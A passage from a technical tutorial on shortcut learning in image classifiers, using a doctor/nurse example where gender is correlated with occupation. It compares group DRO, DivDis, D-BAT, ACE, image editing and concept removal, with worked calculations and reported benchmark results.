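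| NCT | None | 88.0 | 86.1 | Garg and colleagues |
| Just Train Twice | Validation images | 86.7 | 81.1 | Garg and colleagues |
| DFR | Validation images | 92.1 | 86.9 | Garg and colleagues |
| Group DRO | All images | 90.7 | 89.3 | Garg and colleagues |
| Group DRO | All images | 78.6 | 89.0 | Park and colleagues |
| SCER | All images | 91.2 | 91.4 | Park and colleagues |

The two lists differ by 12 points for group DRO on Waterbirds and by 22 points for standard training on CelebA. Differences in training and tuning can evidently affect results more than the choice between the best methods, so a lead of one or two points is weak evidence that one method is better.

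Methods that use full group labels have improved little on Waterbirds since 2019, when Sagawa and colleagues reached 91.4% with group DRO, slightly above SCER's score. On CelebA, the best score with these labels has risen from 88.9% to 91.4%. The larger change is that some methods now come close without any group labels, which matters most to builders whose datasets are too large to label.

Labelling gender in 1,000 photographs is quick, so the builder can use methods that need those labels. A sensible first attempt is to fine-tune a pretrained network with early stopping and equal sampling from the four groups, then compare it with group DRO under a strong penalty. If neither improves accuracy on new photographs of female doctors and male nurses, collecting another 50 of each is likely to help more than a more elaborate method.

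### When another shortcut takes over

Correcting one shortcut can strengthen another. Li and colleagues (2023) called this a "Whac-A-Mole" dilemma.

Adding a desk to the two-input example shows how this happens. Suppose every doctor in the training photographs sits at a desk and no nurse does. The occupation signal has a strength of 1, gender 2 and the desk 1.5. If all three always match the label, the smallest weights that give a margin of 1 are (1, 2, 1.5)/7.25. The builder then adds female doctors at desks and male nurses without them. The smallest weights become (1, 0, 1.5)/3.25, so the classifier does not use gender but relies more on the desk.

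| Image | Margin before the correction | Margin after the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Male doctor at a desk | +1.00 | +1.00 |
| Female doctor at a desk | −0.10 (wrong) | +1.00 |
| Male doctor without a desk | +0.38 | −0.38 (wrong) |

The correction works for the female doctor, and all four combinations of gender and occupation would score 100% on a test set with the same desks. But the network now mislabels a male doctor it used to label correctly. Someone who measured accuracy only by gender and occupation would see an improvement and miss this new error.

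Small datasets can contain such correlations by accident. When Delzer and Bender used SpRAy to look for the gender shortcut in their 1,000 CelebA images, it often grouped the pictures by background colour instead, which suggests that background had become correlated with hair colour in their sample. Another shortcut they had not intended to study was a black bar that appeared in only one class of a set of tissue images.

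If the builder suspects that a second attribute is also a shortcut, the direct remedy is to label it and balance over both attributes. Two occupations, two genders and the presence or absence of a desk make eight groups, and the ten female doctors would be split between two of them. If all ten sit at desks, one of those groups is empty, and reweighting cannot fill it.

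## Breaking the correlation when no conflicting images exist

The complete set contains only 500 male doctors and 500 female nurses. The corrections a builder would try on the partial set rely on images of female doctors or male nurses, and the complete set has none. The information that separates occupation from gender therefore has to come from outside the training set.

### Why the usual corrections fail

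The reweighting factor $1/\hat{p}_g$ is undefined for female doctors and male nurses because their share of the training set, $\hat{p}_g$, is zero, and there are no images to weight. The other two groups each make up half the set, so every image gets a weight of 2. The reweighted loss is therefore twice the ordinary loss, and the same parameters minimise both.

In the complete set, the groups are the same as the classes, so group DRO can correct a network that does worse on nurses than on doctors, but not one that uses only gender, because that network does well on both classes.

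Just Train Twice and Learning from Failure need no gender labels, but they rely on a first network's mistakes. Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022) explain in *Agree to Disagree* that neither method helps under complete correlation, because the shortcut fits every image and the first network has no conflicting images to get wrong. A real network would still make a few mistakes. If it misclassified 2% of the complete set, Just Train Twice would emphasise 20 images of male doctors and female nurses, all of which fit the gender rule.

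Removing gender with an adversary could do harm. When the training images include no male nurses or female doctors, the builder can't weight the four combinations of gender and occupation equally, so the network can keep the adversary from predicting gender only by discarding information about occupation too.

Lee and colleagues tested some of these methods after deleting the rare groups from the Waterbirds training images. Worst-group accuracy was 7.0% with standard training, 26.5% with Just Train Twice and 47.1% with group DRO, all below the 50% expected from random guessing. Group DRO may have done best because it balances the classes, since landbirds outnumber waterbirds by about three to one.

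### Collecting a few conflicting images

The most direct remedy is to find photographs of female doctors and male nurses. Adding ten of each makes the completely correlated set much like the partially correlated one, with the same difficulties.

A few images are much more useful if the builder uses them only to choose between two finished classifiers. On a conflicting image, a pure gender rule is always wrong, while an occupation rule might be right 95% of the time. The builder would then choose the occupation rule 95% of the time with one labelled image, and 99.3% of the time with a majority vote over three. But the builder first needs a classifier for each rule, and standard training produces only one.

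The new photographs should include both men and women in each profession. If 50 female doctors and 50 male nurses come from hospital websites and everyone else comes from a picture library, a network can learn to recognise the website photographs and reverse the gender rule for them, labelling women as doctors and men as nurses. Male doctors and female nurses from the same websites would be counterexamples to this reversed rule.

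### Making conflicting images

An image editor can turn each male doctor into a woman and each female nurse into a man. This gives 1,000 conflicting images with the original clothing and settings, if the editor leaves those unchanged. Editing also creates a new cue, because only the conflicting images are edited. If the editor leaves a visible trace, a network can fit all 2,000 images without using clothing or setting, by predicting occupation from gender in the originals and reversing that rule in the edited images.

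| Image | True label | Label from gender and editing trace |
|---|---|---|
| Male doctor, original | doctor | doctor |
| Female nurse, original | nurse | nurse |
| Male doctor edited into a woman | doctor | doctor |
| Female nurse edited into a man | nurse | nurse |
| Male doctor edited into a different man | doctor | nurse (wrong) |
| Female nurse edited into a different woman | nurse | doctor (wrong) |
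| Real female doctor, original | doctor | nurse (wrong) |

This is an exclusive-or rule, which networks tend to learn slowly, so the network might still learn occupation first. The builder can make the rule fail in training by adding the two kinds of edit in the fifth and sixth rows. To check whether the editor leaves a trace, the builder can train a separate network to tell edited photographs from originals. If that network does no better than chance on new images, the editor probably leaves little trace for the classifier to use.

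Edits that change the clothing are more harmful. If the edited female doctors wear scrubs instead of white coats, the classifier will learn that people in scrubs are doctors, so someone needs to review the edits, as they would for a flip test. The 2026 edited-portrait studies by Chen and colleagues and by Seo and colleagues tested existing models and editors, so they don't show how much training on such images would improve an occupation classifier.

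SpuriVerse, the 2025 benchmark of misleading image features, provides the closest recent evidence. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned two vision-language models, Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5-VL, on mixtures of ordinary images and generated images with a misleading feature. They raised the share of generated images from 0% to 100% in steps of 20 points and tested the models on misleading features absent from the training images. As the share rose, both models did better on those features and worse on ordinary images. Yang and colleagues suspect that the models had learned new shortcuts. A builder who adds edited photographs should keep the originals in the training set and check accuracy on real photographs of all four groups.

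A builder can also train an image generator on the completely correlated set. Scimeca, Rubinstein and colleagues (2023) did this in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles*, using diffusion models, which learn to produce images by removing noise step by step. One training set had only 1,634 face photographs, in which age, ethnicity and gender were completely correlated. The generator still produced some faces with combinations of these traits that were absent from its training set.

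The useful images come from the middle of training. In tests on simple coloured shapes, a generator produced many new combinations early in training, but the images were poor. Later it produced fewer new combinations and better images, and eventually it reproduced the training pattern almost perfectly.

Scimeca and colleagues then trained sets of 100 networks to fit the real faces while disagreeing about the generated ones. They tried five ways of measuring disagreement. Without any of these measures, all 100 networks relied mainly on ethnicity. With generated images, between 77% and 98% still did, and most of the others switched to gender. Average accuracy on faces that followed the training pattern fell from 92% to between 76% and 84%. The paper describes the method as sufficient to remove dependence on the shortcut, which is too generous because at least three quarters of the networks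 still relied on it. Using real images with mixed attributes worked only somewhat better, with 62% to 94% of the networks still relying mainly on ethnicity.

### Learning two rules and choosing one

If two rules fit the labelled data equally well, a builder can try to learn both and choose between them afterwards. Lee and colleagues' method, DivDis, takes this approach and also needs unlabelled photographs, some of which break the pairing of gender and job. For the complete set, these could be photographs from a hospital that employs female doctors and male nurses.

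DivDis trains one network with two output layers, called heads, which share all the earlier layers. Each head has to label the training images correctly. On the unlabelled images, a further term pushes the heads' predictions towards statistical independence. If $\hat{y}_1$ and $\hat{y}_2$ are the two heads' predictions, the term is their mutual information,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MI}} = \sum_{a,\,b} p(\hat{y}_1 = a,\, \hat{y}_2 = b)\, \ln \frac{p(\hat{y}_1 = a,\, \hat{y}_2 = b)}{p(\hat{y}_1 = a)\; p(\hat{y}_2 = b)},$$

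where $a$ and $b$ run over "doctor" and "nurse". It is zero when one head's answer gives no information about the other's. The full objective is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}(f_1) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}(f_2) + \lambda_1 \mathcal{L}_{\text{MI}} + \lambda_2 \big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}(f_1) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}(f_2)\big].$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}$ is the ordinary cross-entropy loss. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}$ is a penalty that grows as a head's overall mix of predictions on the unlabelled images moves away from an expected mix, such as half doctors and half nurses. The constants $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ weight the extra terms.

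Suppose there are 400 unlabelled photographs, 100 from each group. The table shows the extra terms for four pairs of heads.

| Head 1 | Head 2 | Images on which they agree | Mutual information | Penalty on the mix of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Gender | 400 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Gender | Opposite of gender | 0 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Gender | Always "doctor" | 200 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Gender | Occupation | 200 | 0 | 0 |

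Only the last pair avoids both penalties. Lee and colleagues chose independence over disagreement because a head that reverses the gender rule on the unlabelled images, as in the second row, disagrees with the other head every time but still uses gender.

To choose a head, the builder has someone label the occupation in the few unlabelled photographs on which the two heads disagree most, 16 by default. These would mostly be female doctors and male nurses, but nobody has to label gender. The head that classifies more of these photographs correctly becomes the classifier.

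Labelling a random sample also works but takes more labels, because the heads agree on many of the images. Lee and colleagues prove that with $N$ heads,

$$m = \frac{2\,(\ln 2N - \ln \delta)}{\Delta^2}$$

random labels are enough to find the best head with probability $1 - \delta$, where $\Delta$ is the difference in error between the best two. If the occupation head is right on 95% of the 400 photographs and the gender head on 50%, then 44 labels give 95% confidence.

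Grad-CAM can sometimes replace the labels. On MNIST-CIFAR, where each image joins a digit to a photograph of a car or truck, one head's heat map highlighted the digit and the other's highlighted the vehicle. With nurses and doctors, both maps might cover the same person, which would make choosing between the heads harder.

### How well DivDis works

On fully correlated Waterbirds, DivDis reached a worst-group accuracy of 82.4%, compared with 34.8% for an ordinary ensemble of two networks. Using the same kind of labels to choose the better network in the ordinary ensemble raised its score only to 36.0%. The improvement therefore comes from learning two different rules, since choosing between two networks can't produce a rule that neither has learned.

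Lee and colleagues also compared DivDis with two methods that train on the extra labelled images. One adds conflicting images to standard training, and the other retrains the last layer on a small balanced set. DivDis with 4 labels outperformed both methods with 128 labels. The comparison favours DivDis somewhat, because it also used the whole unlabelled collection, but unlabelled photographs are usually much easier to get than labelled ones.

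The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent on fully correlated image data. Guessing gives 50% in every row.

| Label | Spurious attribute | Standard training | Group DRO | DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird or landbird | Background | 7.0 | 47.1 | 82.4 |
| Mouth slightly open | Lipstick | 57.0 | 59.3 | 85.6 |
| Attractive | Smiling | 41.1 | 61.3 | 68.5 |
| Wavy hair | High cheekbones | 71.9 | 83.7 | 67.1 |
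| Heavy makeup | Big lips | 23.0 | 21.7 | 73.5 |

DivDis came last on wavy hair, where standard training already did fairly well. On MNIST-CIFAR, it labelled over 75% of the vehicles correctly, while standard training, group DRO and Just Train Twice did no better than guessing. When the training images were as mixed as the test images, all the methods had similar accuracy.

None of the CelebA tasks in the table uses gender as the spurious attribute. On the standard hair-colour task, which has some blond men in the training set, DivDis scored only 55.0%, whether or not it was tuned with group labels. Lee and colleagues report that Just Train Twice scored 81.1% when tuned with group labels and 40.6% without them. Blond men are also scarce in the unlabelled images, which may partly explain DivDis's low score.

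Results were less encouraging for a natural shortcut in chest X-rays. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and many of the patients with one already had a chest drain to treat it. For patients without a drain, DivDis raised the AUC from 71.7% to 73.7%. Even this small gain required extra knowledge, because Lee and colleagues had picked the unlabelled images so that half showed a drain.

Hospital photographs contain many cues, and occupation may be one of the harder ones to learn. In another experiment, Lee and colleagues combined four small pictures in each image, all perfectly correlated with the label, and used DivDis to train four heads. The best head for each picture scored 99.4% on handwritten digits, 75.1% on house numbers, 66.1% on clothing and 53.4% on CIFAR photographs. A network trained on the CIFAR photographs alone reached 68.7%, so the DivDis heads had learned very little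 of the hardest feature.

### How many unlabelled images must break the pairing

Pagliardini and colleagues' method, D-BAT, trains two networks in turn. The first gets standard training. The second has to fit the same labelled images while disagreeing with the first on the unlabelled ones. For each unlabelled image, its loss includes the penalty

$$\mathcal{A} = -\ln\big[\,p_1(\text{doctor})\, p_2(\text{nurse}) + p_1(\text{nurse})\, p_2(\text{doctor})\,\big],$$

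where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two networks' probabilities. The expression in brackets is the chance that two answers drawn from those probabilities differ.

On fully correlated images that joined digits to clothing, accuracy on the clothing rose from 52.9% with standard training to 94.8%. On digits joined to vehicles, accuracy on the vehicles rose from 50.0% to 73.3%. The unlabelled images can show different classes, but the gains were then smaller. Accuracy on the clothing was 89.0% when they showed other kinds of clothing, and accuracy on the vehicles was 58.0% when they showed animals and other objects instead of cars and trucks. Photographs of pharmacists and paramedics might therefore help with nurses and doctors, though probably less than photographs of nurses and doctors would.

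Lee and colleagues object that two rules can disagree everywhere and still use the same feature, while Pagliardini and colleagues object that rules using different features can still have high mutual information. Both objections are right, but for different unlabelled data. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) shows that DivDis works best when half the unlabelled images conflict with the training pattern, and D-BAT when all of them do. At other proportions, accuracy fell by up to 30 points, and both methods dropped to chance when no unlabelled image conflicted.

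Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, try to avoid this dependence. Their method, ACE, also trains two heads, but pushes them to disagree only on the unlabelled images where they already disagree most. The builder sets a minimum share of images that conflict. With 2,000 unlabelled photographs and a minimum of 10%, ACE takes the $k = 100$ images most likely to be "doctor" for head 1 and "nurse" for head 2, called $T_{DN}$, and the 100 most likely to be the reverse, called $T_{ND}$. It then minimises

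$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{x \in T_{DN}} \big[\ell(f_1(x), D) + \ell(f_2(x), N)\big] + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{x \in T_{ND}} \big[\ell(f_1(x), N) + \ell(f_2(x), D)\big],$$

where $D$ is "doctor", $N$ is "nurse" and $\ell$ is the cross-entropy loss. The method picks the images again as the heads change. The heads remain free to agree on everything else.

The next table shows each method's penalty when one head uses gender and the other uses occupation, which is the pair of rules the builder wants. Both heads give their answer a probability of 0.98, and the conflicting images are half female doctors and half male nurses. The methods use different scales, so penalties can be compared only within a row.

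| Method | No unlabelled image conflicts | 10% conflict | 50% conflict | All conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DivDis | 0.53 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.53 |
| D-BAT | 3.24 | 2.92 | 1.64 | 0.04 |
| ACE, minimum of 10% | 7.86 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

A high value means training can reduce the penalty by moving away from the right pair. ACE avoids this as long as the true share of conflicting photographs is at least the minimum. If only 2% of the 2,000 photographs conflict, at least 160 of the 200 that ACE picks will be ordinary images, and ACE will still push the heads to disagree about them.

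Daniels and colleagues tested all three methods on six datasets, including CelebA with hair colour and gender completely correlated. ACE with a minimum of 10% did best when 10% of the unlabelled images conflicted, but its accuracy fell as that share rose. With the minimum raised to 50%, it did best at shares of 50% and above and poorly below that, so the builder still needs a reasonable idea of the share. Daniels and colleagues suggest trying several minimums and keeping the highest one that doesn't noticeably raise the validation loss. However, they used test results to help choose the cut-off, which they call ad hoc.

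A builder could label occupation and gender in 200 of the unlabelled photographs to estimate the share that conflict. If 10% do, this would also produce about 20 labelled conflicting images, enough to choose between two heads.

ACE also works when the correlation is only partial. On standard Waterbirds, its worst-group accuracy was 70.9%, compared with 67.7% for DivDis and 33.1% for D-BAT. The 3-point lead over DivDis is weak evidence that ACE is better, because the DivDis result varied by about 8 points between runs and Lee and colleagues reported 85.6% for DivDis on the same dataset.

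*Combining Diverse Feature Priors* (2021) uses the unlabelled images differently. It pairs a model that favours shapes with one that favours textures, and each labels images for the other to learn from. This method also assumes that the correlation does not hold in the unlabelled images. *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (2024) proposes a version of D-BAT that needs no separate unlabelled collection. This version would not be enough for the complete set, where classifying by gender and classifying by occupation give the same label for every image.

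### When two different rules are both wrong

Two heads can disagree without either using occupation, since one might use gender and the other the colour of the wall. Benoit and colleagues prove that variety alone guarantees very little. For example, four unlabelled photographs can be labelled in seven ways such that any two labellings agree on at most two photographs and none gets more than two right. A builder could train seven heads, one for each labelling, and none would do better than guessing on those photographs.

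These methods work in practice because networks learn some rules more readily than others, so the results depend heavily on the choice of network. On fully correlated Waterbirds and a second dataset, Benoit and colleagues found gaps of 10 to 20 points between the best pretrained network and the next best. With its second-best network, DivDis had a worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds of 49.4% using two heads and 48.4% using five. Accuracy on ImageNet did not predict which network would do well.

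Which network performs best also depends on the unlabelled images. Benoit and colleagues kept the training data fixed and ran D-BAT with two collections of unlabelled images. A fully connected network scored 89.2% with the first collection and 55.4% with the second, while ResNet-18 scored 56.7% and 77.0%.

Pagliardini and colleagues report that larger networks trained with D-BAT can more easily find an unrelated way to disagree, such as recognising which images come from the unlabelled collection. They therefore gave the disagreement penalty less weight in larger networks, and the weight ranged from 1 down to one millionth across their experiments. For hospital photographs, the unlabelled images should look as much like the training images as possible, apart from the pairing of gender and occupation.

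### Showing the network where to look

Someone who knows which parts of a photograph show the occupation can give the network that information. In *Towards Robust Classification Model by Counterfactual and Invariant Data Generation*, Chang, Adam and Goldenberg (2021) used outlines of the labelled object to scramble the background while keeping the label, to remove the object and train the network not to give the original label, and to penalise the network for sensitivity to pixels outside the object.

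They tested these on ImageNet-9, which has nine broad object classes. In one test set, each object appears on a background from a different class. The last column gives a score out of 100 for how well a heat map picks out the object in those images.

| Training | Accuracy, original images (%) | Accuracy, swapped backgrounds (%) | Focus on the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 82.0 | 47.5 | 58.2 |
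| Weak penalty outside the object | 82.5 | 48.5 | 58.8 |
| Strong penalty outside the object | 80.8 | 45.9 | 61.2 |
| Object removed | 80.5 | 50.0 | 58.7 |
| Background scrambled | 83.5 | 53.3 | 61.6 |
| All three | 81.9 | 55.5 | 61.2 |

The best combination gained 8 points on swapped backgrounds, a modest improvement for a method that needs an outline for every image. The strong penalty made the network focus on the object about as much as scrambling did, but accuracy fell. A heat map that highlights the right region is therefore not good evidence that the training worked. The backgrounds in ImageNet-9 are not completely correlated with the labels, so these figures may not carry over to the complete set.

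For nurses and doctors, the builder could outline the clothing and equipment and scramble everything else, including the face. But the outline would still show the person's build and the cut of the clothes. Chang and colleagues designed their method for features in different parts of the image, whereas the visual cues to gender and occupation overlap.

Removing the object causes a further problem when there are only two labels. If the network is trained not to predict "nurse" for a woman without her uniform, it can only predict "doctor". The builder would instead have to train it to give each label a probability of 50%, and a similar target worked poorly in Chang and colleagues' experiments.

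A written phrase can replace hand-drawn outlines. In 2022, Petryk and colleagues proposed using a vision-language model to turn a phrase into a rough map of the image regions the classifier should use, and they tested the idea on a fully correlated version of Waterbirds. For hospital photographs, "a stethoscope" or "a uniform" would be a safer phrase than "a nurse", since a vision-language model may associate "nurse" with women's faces.

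### Removing gender as a concept

A builder can also find a direction for gender in the network's features and remove it, but this fails if the direction comes from the complete set. In the two-input example with $k = 2$, every doctor has the inputs (1, 2) and every nurse has (−1, −2), so the direction that separates men from women, (1, 2), also separates doctors from nurses. Removing it turns every training image into (0, 0), which leaves no information about occupation.

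If the builder used pictures of men and women in which gender and occupation were unrelated, the direction would be (0, 1). Removing it would leave 1 for doctors and −1 for nurses, whatever their gender. In real pictures, though, gender usually correlates with other features. *Probing the Probes* (2025) shows that a direction can separate examples of a concept from other images very accurately while relying heavily on features that merely accompany the concept. If the women in the concept pictures smile more often than the men, the direction will partly represent smiling, and removing it may leave some of the gender signal in place. The builder therefore can't conclude that a direction is right just because it distinguishes men from women accurately.

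### Comparing the options

Every option needs some real photographs of female doctors and male nurses for the final test, so it makes sense to start by collecting these and seeing how many are available. If there are only a few dozen, the builder can use about 16 to choose between two heads and keep the rest for testing.

| Option | What it assumes | What it costs | What it cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
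| Collecting conflicting images | The new source supplies all four groups | Finding the photographs and checking their labels | Another shortcut that all the photographs share |
| Editing photographs | The editor changes gender and leaves the signs of occupation alone | Several edits per photograph and human review | Small changes that reviewers miss |
| Training a generator on the complete set | The generator produces new combinations before it copies the pattern | Training a generator and many classifiers | Most of the classifiers keeping the shortcut |
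| DivDis | About half the unlabelled images conflict | Unlabelled photographs and about 16 labels | Neither head using occupation |
| D-BAT | Nearly all the unlabelled images conflict | Unlabelled photographs, a second network and careful tuning | The second network disagreeing for an unrelated reason |
| ACE | At least a chosen share of the unlabelled images conflict | Unlabelled photographs, a few labels and trials of several shares | Heads that disagree about an unrelated feature |
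| Outlines or language | Occupation and gender appear in different parts of the image | An outline for each photograph, or a well-chosen phrase | Signs of gender inside the chosen region |
| Removing a gender direction | The direction does not overlap with occupation | Pictures of men and women from outside the training set | Lost information about occupation, or gender cues that remain |
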